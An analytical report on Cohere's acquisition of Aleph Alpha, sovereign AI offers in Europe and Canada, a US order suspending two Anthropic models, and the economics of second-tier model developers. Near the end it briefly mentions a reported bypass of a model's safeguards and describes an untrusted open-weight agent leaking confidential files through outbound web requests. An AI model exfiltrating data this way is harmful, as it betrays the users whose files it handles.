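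In France, Google supplies software to S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls. S3NS runs the software in French data centres. In December 2025 the French cybersecurity agency certified the service under SecNumCloud, a standard that also limits foreign ownership. This suggests American technology can pass a strict European test if a European company owns and runs the servers.

### OpenAI for Germany

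OpenAI for Germany could become the most direct threat to Cohere's plans in the country, because it would offer a frontier lab's models through a German operator. SAP, OpenAI and Microsoft announced it in September 2025 and planned to launch it in 2026 (SAP, 2025), but none of them appears to have announced a launch by early December.

Officials and researchers would use tools such as ChatGPT on Delos Cloud. OpenAI would supply the models and Microsoft the cloud technology, while Delos would run the service in Germany. TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI* reports that SAP has committed to adding AI chips, with a planned total of 4,000. That is slightly more than Mistral used to train Large 4, so computing capacity should not be a problem.

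Delos largely meets concerns about where the service runs and who staffs it. Its exposure to American courts is less clear, because its owner, SAP, does business in the United States, as STACKIT's owner does. The companies have not disclosed who would hold the model weights or encryption keys. OpenAI says it wants to work "with local partners", but a German operator can't legally keep running a proprietary model if OpenAI ends its licence.

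Delos is recruiting companies to bring it customers. In June 2026 the French IT company Sopra Steria agreed to help public bodies move to Delos Cloud, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026). Sopra Steria also won part of a French contract for Mistral's products, so it can recommend American technology in one country and a European model in another.

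### Anthropic outside the United States

Anthropic has no sovereign cloud of its own and doesn't give customers Claude's weights. The promises it can make to foreign customers depend on where they buy. On Bedrock, Amazon's main service for language models, Amazon processes the data within its own systems, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic launches Claude Platform on AWS with managed AI agent tools*. The customer can choose a European region. By contrast, Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS outside Amazon's security boundary, according to AWS (2026). Its only processing options are worldwide or the United States, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*.

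Claude on Microsoft's Foundry has a similar problem. InfoQ reports that in July 2026 customers could choose an address in Sweden, but the processing could take place anywhere. Anthropic was the data processor, and its safety staff could review text that automatic filters had flagged. Anthropic's page *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists European processing on Foundry as "coming soon". Canadian customers can keep Claude's processing in Canada only through Amazon.

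Anthropic also required customers of Fable 5, its most capable general model in June 2026, to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. This is a serious obstacle for a hospital or law firm. Cohere's Model Vault stores no prompts or responses by default.

The table applies four of the five questions to the main American offers.

| Service | Where the data sit | Whose courts can demand them | Who operates it and can switch it off | Who holds the running weights |
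|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon European Sovereign Cloud | Germany | German and probably US | Amazon's staff in the EU | Amazon, or the customer if it installs its own model |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | EU, if the customer chooses | European and US | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Azure Local, disconnected | Customer's building | Customer's own | Customer | Customer |
| Google air-gapped | Customer's building | Customer's own | Customer or contractor | Customer, in protected form |
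| OpenAI for Germany (planned) | Germany | German, possibly US | Delos Cloud | Unpublished |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Region the customer chooses | That region's and US | Amazon | Amazon |

Delos is the exception on the fifth question, ownership, because it belongs to a German company. It still depends on Microsoft and OpenAI for its technology.

### When Washington cut off two Claude models

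The strongest evidence so far that customers can suddenly lose access to American AI came on 12 June 2026. Under an export control directive, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which has powerful hacking abilities, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, Americans included, because it saw no other way to comply at once. Its other models stayed available.

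Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding.

A week later, early testers of Mythos such as Cisco and the security company Dragos still had access to a preview version, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). By 27 June the US government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). ENISA had access by 10 September, three months after selected partners first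 received the model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

European governments looked for ways to prevent a repeat. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that leaders at a G7 summit in Évian discussed exempting "trusted partners" from such blocks. That would speed up access for allies but leave Washington to decide who counts as one. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi's *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (2026). European servers alone would not have helped in June, because the order applied to foreign users wherever they were.

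Companies with employees of several nationalities have a further problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises them to consider whether they need controls based on the nationality of their AI users. It would be impractical for a Canadian bank to run an assistant that only its American employees could use.

Cohere and Mistral can fairly cite the episode when selling their models. The order would not have affected a customer running Command A+ on its own servers. But the cutoff affected only two models, and a bank using an older Claude model or one from OpenAI kept its access. A sensible customer might therefore keep its American supplier and install a weaker local model as a backup, which would earn Cohere much less than replacing the supplier.

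### Models that stay inside the labs

The labs may also decide to hold models back themselves. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down enough to build AI safely. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to a passage of the essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A few days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt the companies can ever safely release their strongest internal models. Staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

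A long pause in releases by the leading labs could help smaller developers. Suppose Cohere is a year behind the best model a bank can buy, and improves as fast as the leading labs have until now. If those labs released nothing better for six months, Cohere would be only six months behind. Customers would also have less reason to wait for the next American model before signing a contract.

Cohere would have to share this benefit. Amodei writes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. Free Chinese models are already ahead of Cohere's, so a pause long enough for Cohere to catch up with the best American products would probably let the Chinese models catch up too. If only one lab held its models back, the others could take its customers.

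The gap could also grow without customers seeing it. A lab that keeps a model internal can still use it to write code and improve the next one. If it later releases that next model, customers will see several generations of progress at once. In the meantime, the lab might offer the internal model to a few chosen organisations, as happened with Mythos. An American bank with access could find flaws in its software of a kind that a European bank using Cohere would miss in its own, and attackers might find the European bank's flaws first.

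Stricter safety standards could hurt Cohere and Mistral more directly. Amodei proposes that US law require developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing. If European governments adopted similar rules and demanded reliable misuse filters, an open-weight developer would struggle to comply, because anyone with the weights can remove the filters. Command A+ is probably too weak for such rules to matter yet, but they might affect a successor that matched today's frontier models.

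When US models are withheld, second-tier suppliers have a better sales argument but probably a worse competitive position over several years. A ministry that needs document search can manage with a less capable model, but a cyber defence agency might have to accept the US government's conditions for access because no supplier outside the United States could offer an equivalent.

### What public bodies and banks have chosen

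Most buyers have stayed with American suppliers, although the largest published contracts are for cloud services and office software rather than language models. In September 2025 the British defence ministry gave Google a £400 million contract for an isolated cloud. The German armed forces' IT company chose Google's air-gapped system the same year and plans two separate installations by the end of 2027. The price is undisclosed. So the German armed forces, who turned away from Palantir, accept American technology when they can run it themselves.

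Germany's federal government spent just over €200 million on Microsoft licences in 2024, more than ten times the full value of Aleph Alpha's framework agreement with the Federal Employment Agency. In late 2025 Bavaria was negotiating a Microsoft contract for its administration that critics expected to cost nearly €1 billion over five years.

Banks have made similar choices. The Spanish bank BBVA agreed in December 2025 to give ChatGPT to all 120,000 employees. In Canada, BMO named Amazon its preferred cloud provider in 2021, and CIBC chose Microsoft as its main one. Anthropic's customers include Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's $1.7 trillion oil fund, and the European Parliament. The Parliament, which is debating rules that favour European cloud providers, uses Claude through Amazon to make 2.1 million archive documents easier to search.

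Amazon's sovereign cloud has had a slower start than its launch statement suggests. Amazon says the energy company EWE, the medical university in Cottbus and the educational publisher Sanoma Learning have "already chosen" it, but in the same statement the university and Sanoma say they look forward to exploring what it can do. Political support is stronger. Germany's digital minister Karsten Wildberger, who also backed the Cohere merger, welcomed the launch, and the head of the Federal Office for Information Security called such services the future of hyperscalers in Europe.

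Some buyers have left US suppliers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source programs on about 30,000 workstations. It expects to save more than €15 million a year on licences, against a one-off cost of €9 million. The ICC decided in 2025 to move to openDesk, an open-source office package from a German state-owned company. Both chose open-source software, much as Baden-Württemberg did with F13, so their decisions are not evidence of demand for a commercial alternative such as Cohere.

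There is little evidence that banks reject American AI models. InfoQ quotes an anonymous commenter who said a large Dutch bank forbids Claude on Microsoft's platform because of where the data may go. The bank may well use Claude through Amazon or OpenAI's models on Microsoft's European servers. InfoQ also quotes a LinkedIn comment by an IT architect in cancer care, whose organisation uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft because it needs guaranteed processing in the EU. Buyers like these care about where their data is held but don't require the supplier to be non-American.

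These questions are becoming more common, however. According to EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow*, SAP's finance chief, Dominik Asam, said in October 2026 that clients regularly ask whether a model could send their data somewhere unsuitable. SAP offers them more than 70 models, so a worried client can switch models without changing its software supplier.

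Political plans for European AI don't always lead to purchases. Gerke reports in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* that Germany has withdrawn from the proposed framework contract with Mistral and SAP, which leaves the Franco-German project without one of its two governments. Cohere faces a similar risk, because its hopes in Germany also depend on a contract that the government has yet to sign.

### Why American suppliers often win

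The most obvious reason to choose a US company is that its models are better. A bank that buys a US model for its programmers may also prefer to use it everywhere else, because a second supplier means another security review, another contract and more staff training.

Existing contracts can make an American model seem almost free. Large customers often promise to spend a fixed amount with a cloud company in return for a discount. Suppose a bank has committed €50 million to Microsoft over three years but expects to use only €45 million. It can spend the remaining €5 million on AI at no extra cost, because it owes Microsoft the money anyway. InfoQ notes that Claude on Microsoft's Foundry platform counts towards such commitments. The bank would have to pay for a direct contract with Cohere on top of the €50 million.

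Bundling works similarly for office software. A ministry that already uses Microsoft's email and documents can add Microsoft's assistant using its existing accounts and access rights. Cohere's North has to connect to those systems first. Even if North were cheaper, connecting it could cost more than the ministry would save on licences.

Sovereignty rules can offset these advantages where they apply. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* reports that a former negotiator of the EU's AI Act thinks excluding foreign providers outright would be neither practical nor competitive. She thinks Europe should instead judge whether those providers can meet its rules. If governments follow that advice, American companies will keep adapting their products to each new requirement, which they can afford to do.

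Cohere has partly adapted by selling through its competitors. Customers of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds may be able to pay for its models from their existing spending commitments. When Microsoft announced in December 2025 that its spending in Canada would reach C$19 billion between 2023 and 2027, it also promised to work with Cohere on offering Cohere's models. Selling this way brings Cohere customers it might never reach alone, but they keep their American cloud provider and can switch to an OpenAI model in the same catalogue.

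## What has happened to other second-tier model developers

Second-tier developers train their own large models with far less money and computing power than the frontier labs. A few have raised enough to stay independent, as Mistral did in September 2026. Others have joined a larger company or lost their researchers to one. Cohere and Aleph Alpha took a different route, in which one start-up buys another with its own shares.

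### Deals that take the staff and leave the company

A large company can get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it, by licensing its technology and hiring the people who built it. Three American start-ups made deals of this kind in 2024: Inflection with Microsoft, Adept with Amazon, and Character.AI with Google.

In such a deal, the licence fee goes to the start-up, which can pass it on to its shareholders. The researchers who leave negotiate their pay with the new employer, while those who stay depend on what is left of the fee. Suppose investors have put $400 million into a start-up and a cloud company pays it $500 million for a licence. If the investors' contract lets them recover their money first, they take $400 million, leaving $100 million for the founders, other staff and any further research. The start-up keeps its name and its old models but would need a new team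 to train a competitive successor.

This kind of deal shows a gap in the fifth question of control, who owns the supplier, because the owner can stay the same while the people who make the product leave. A ministry with a copy of the weights could keep running its model, but the supplier could no longer produce updates.

Cohere's government shareholders may have little protection against such a deal. An American company could license Cohere's models and hire its research team while Cohere stayed incorporated and headquartered in Canada. A German veto over a sale of Cohere might not apply either, because nobody would be selling shares. Canada's best published safeguard is the promise of 1,000 technical jobs by 2030, since Ottawa could withhold unpaid instalments if the researchers left. A contract that also covered exclusive licences and the departure of key staff would protect both governments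 better.

### Buyers with another business to support

AMD, the American chip designer, bought the Finnish developer Silo AI in 2024. Its rival Nvidia reportedly held talks with AI21 of Israel. A chip maker can profit from a model developer even if the models lose money, because researchers who make models run well on its chips help it sell more chips. It therefore has a reason to keep paying for research, but also to favour its own hardware. A Finnish authority that had chosen Silo AI as a domestic supplier would now be dealing with an American-owned one.

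In 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed his AI company, xAI. A founder with a second business can use its income and borrowing power to pay for training that model sales would not cover. But if the models fail to earn back their cost, shareholders who invested in SpaceX for its rockets also lose money.

Cohere's founders have no such company to fall back on, but Aleph Alpha had something close in Schwarz Group, a shareholder and customer that had its own cloud and had placed a former manager in charge. Schwarz Group could have bought out the other owners and run Aleph Alpha as a department of Schwarz Digits. By exchanging its shares for a stake in Cohere instead, it gets a supplier with current models and shares the cost of training with other investors.

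| Kind of outcome | Examples | What the old owners get | Who can train the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and hiring | Inflection, Adept, Character.AI | Their shares, plus any of the fee the start-up passes on | Mainly the company that hired the staff |
| Purchase by a chip maker | Silo AI | The purchase price | The buyer, if it keeps the team |
| Absorption into a founder's other company | xAI | A stake in a broader business, if paid in shares | The enlarged company |
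| Takeover by another start-up | Aleph Alpha (agreed) | About 10% of the combined company, reportedly | Cohere |
| Independence with new investors | Mistral | Their existing shares, diluted by the new ones | The developer itself |

Aleph Alpha's shareholders are less certain of how much money they will receive than sellers paid in cash. Their Cohere shares are worth about $2 billion at the October valuation, but they can sell them only when Cohere lists on a stock market or they find a private buyer.

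### Why training favours large companies

A developer pays to train a model before the first customer signs, and the cost is the same however many customers follow. If a new model cost $300 million to train and stayed competitive for a year, that would be 1% of the $30 billion in annual recurring revenue (ARR) that The Next Web reported for Anthropic in April, but 71% of Cohere's estimated $424 million. If Cohere still earns the gross margin of about 70% given in its leaked investor memo, the model would use up all of its gross profit, leaving nothing for sales staff or offices.

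The problem gets worse if each generation costs more than the last while the price of a given level of ability falls. For a developer that charges by the amount of text, revenue is the price *p* multiplied by the quantity sold *q*, so a training bill *F* takes up this share of revenue:

F / (p × q)

If a developer's bill doubles and its price halves, it has to sell four times as much text to keep the bill at the same share of revenue. Prices can fall very quickly, as they did for Mistral's Large 4. Cohere's fees for private deployments are less exposed to falling prices, but a customer can still compare them with the cost of running a free model.

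The largest companies also spend on a scale that Cohere can't approach. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of roughly $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. Cohere's funding round of about $5 billion, if investors fill it, equals 0.7% of that. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cohere, because the $740 billion also pays for ordinary cloud servers and for computing that the companies rent to others. But it covers only one year, and Cohere's round may have to last for several.

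Computing power is also concentrated in two countries. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China hold 90% of it (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*). Cohere and Mistral are among the few prominent developers based elsewhere.

A small developer can survive by staying behind the frontier. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves every year, a company that reaches it two years late pays a quarter of the price. The Information has reported that smaller developers burn less cash because they don't try to build state-of-the-art models. Nick Frosst says Cohere has spent "orders of magnitude less" on training than some competitors, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls of our economy*, which taken literally means a hundredth or less. But training gets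 cheaper for every follower, so a company that waits soon has to compete with free models of similar quality.

A merger can help by spreading the training bill over more customers, but Aleph Alpha adds little revenue. Adding its last reported ARR of about $24 million to Cohere's would reduce a $300 million training bill from 71% of ARR to 67%. The merger also removes few duplicate training costs, since Aleph Alpha had already stopped trying to match the best general-purpose models. Cohere and Mistral would save far more by merging.

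### Consolidation, rescue or political exception

The deal can be seen as the start of consolidation among peers. The two companies started with the same business and sell to the same kind of customer. In April, Fortune (2026) described the merger as an attempt to combine resources across borders to avoid being left out of the AI race, rather than to win it. Cohere also announced in October that it planned to acquire the security company AISLE, and in November it reported that the purchase was complete.

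But AISLE doesn't train competing language models, so buying it is ordinary expansion. Aleph Alpha is also a small addition to Cohere. Mistral, the most obvious candidate for a second merger, has just raised €3 billion to continue alone. If more developers of general-purpose models merged and closed one of their training programmes, the case for consolidation would be much stronger.

Aleph Alpha's situation before the deal supports a different interpretation, that Cohere rescued a company that had stopped competing as a model developer. Tech.eu notes that Aleph Alpha had already turned from building large language models to helping organisations use them, and was planning job cuts. But it still had specialised models, public contracts and a rich shareholder, so it may have been closer to stagnation than collapse.

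The price of about $2 billion is compatible with a rescue, even though a buyer that saves a struggling company usually gets a discount. Cohere is paying in shares, so the price depends on Cohere's own valuation. If investors fill the Series E, the shares issued to Aleph Alpha's owners will shrink from 10% of the company to about 8%. If Cohere's value then falls back to the $7 billion of autumn 2025, those shares will be worth about $560 million, slightly less than Aleph Alpha's earlier valuation of roughly half a billion euros.

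The political interpretation best explains why the deal took this form. A Canadian start-up was an acceptable buyer for Germany's former national champion, but an American cloud company probably would not have been. Germany had the power to block the takeover and negotiated special rights. Canada then agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion, nearly as much as it had recently promised to all Canadian venture capital, according to Scott.

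The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement describes the country's stake as a "commercial investment" made alongside private investors. There is some support for this description. Ottawa would provide about 23% of a full $5 billion round, with other investors supplying the rest, and Cohere's revenue was already growing quickly before the federal investment. Government support probably made the merger easier and the round larger, but it does not explain why banks and telecoms companies buy Cohere's software.

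Other developers could get help similar to Cohere's. Canada's AI strategy, published in summer 2026, confirmed that the government would take stakes in the country's most promising AI companies, and AI minister Evan Solomon told BetaKit that the Cohere investment would not be a one-off. But such help would still depend on governments willing to put up the money and accept each other's conditions, which most start-ups can't arrange for themselves.

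Rescue best explains why Aleph Alpha was available, and politics best explains why it went to Cohere on such good terms. Consolidation among peers is the weakest of these explanations, because Cohere trains competitive general-purpose models and Aleph Alpha had stopped doing so.

### The founders' case against "frontier fatalism"

Cohere's three founders say they want to do more than survive behind the leaders. When the company announced the first close of its Series E, they published a blog post about who gets to build frontier AI. The headline of Dina (2026) includes the phrase *‘Frontier fatalism’*, which appears to refer to the belief that only a few very rich companies can build the most advanced models, so everyone else should give up trying. Mark Carney complained the same day that the most powerful systems are "concentrated in a very small number of companies" and countries.

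Cohere's tone has changed since February 2026, when BetaKit's *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst wants to build more Canadian, less Silicon Valley-centric AI* described the company as betting on smaller, custom models for businesses instead of chasing "do-everything" frontier models. The new money will pay for new models, computing and products for regulated industries, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cohere lève jusqu'à 7 Md$ canadien pour accélérer dans l'IA souveraine*, which cites Reuters. Cohere is therefore continuing to train models, unlike a start-up that has sold its research team.

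Aidan Gomez set out the political part of the argument in a June essay for Fortune (2026), days after the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. Gomez wants nations to be able to rely on several providers while keeping their own values, languages and laws. He offers the alliance between Canada and Germany as a blueprint and says governments can take Cohere's models into "full custody". They can do this only if a developer outside the leading group keeps making models worth using.

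Gomez also argues that Cohere is a safer source because it builds its models "completely from scratch", with no outside dependencies except chips. Cohere presented Command A+ as a secure alternative at a time when open models increasingly come from China, according to BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source*. Customers that distrust both American control and Chinese training have few other suppliers to choose from.

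The financial part of the argument is weaker. Cohere's low training costs show that it can build useful models cheaply, but not that it can build the best ones. Command A+ was well behind the leading models when it came out. With a few billion dollars, Cohere might narrow that gap, but it would have to keep raising money to stay there because the leaders will keep training too. In 2024 Goldman wrote that a failure by Cohere would suggest that only the technology giants could compete. That worry has so far been justified for the most capable models, although Cohere has found plenty of customers who don't need them.

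### Specialising or building on open models

The opposing view is that money spent on chasing the frontier would do more good elsewhere. In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that Europe needs the most useful models rather than the most powerful ones, and should work towards wide adoption over the long term. His essay answers *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario from June 2026 in which Europe sinks into irrelevance because it invests too little. *Europe 2031* calls for heavy spending on computing power, which Caudron rejects.

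The June order cut off foreign users of two models without bringing down the world order, and a foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of them would have lost it. Caudron underestimates such smaller uses of power when he thinks the fear of foreign domination is exaggerated because no superpower could use AI as a weapon without causing that collapse. His case for adoption is stronger, since an office that has not connected any model to its files gains nothing from a slightly better one.

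Baden-Württemberg's F13 assistant cost just under €2 million to develop over 2024 and 2025. Cohere's full funding round could pay for more than 2,000 projects of that size. A company that followed this approach would take an open-weight model, train it further on a customer's examples and spend most of its money on search, security and installation. It would avoid the largest training bills and could switch to a better model every few months. Aleph Alpha adopted much of this approach in 2024 and still struggled to grow, though it had other problems too.

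Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* argues that untrusted models can leak data even when customers host them themselves, though Cohere has a commercial interest in warning against other developers' models. A model working as an agent with access to both confidential files and the internet could include a file's contents in a request to an outside website. Air-gapped systems can't leak data this way, so their owners have less reason to pay Cohere for a model of trusted origin than banks whose agents need to use the web.

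Developers could also specialise on top of American models. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), Cristina Caffarra attacks one such proposal, by Anton Leicht. Leicht accepts that Europe has valuable industrial data and expertise but lacks frontier models. Caffarra replies that tying European industry to the American labs would lead to further capture. A machine maker that built its products around one lab's model would find it expensive to switch, and the lab could raise its price or lose permission to supply the company.

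An open-weight model avoids that problem because the machine maker can keep its copy. But every company that specialises in this way depends on another company to fund and release the next model. If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights, or governments banned their use, the existing copies would slowly become outdated. Cohere's ability to train models is useful as insurance against this, even when its models are not the best available.

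Cohere doesn't need to match the frontier labs to provide insurance. A model that is a year behind, runs on two chips and comes with permission to keep it would cover most of the office work that ministries and banks now buy AI for. Cohere would get more for its money by training such models regularly and spending the rest on search and installation than by trying to beat rivals that spend as much as its entire funding round every few days.
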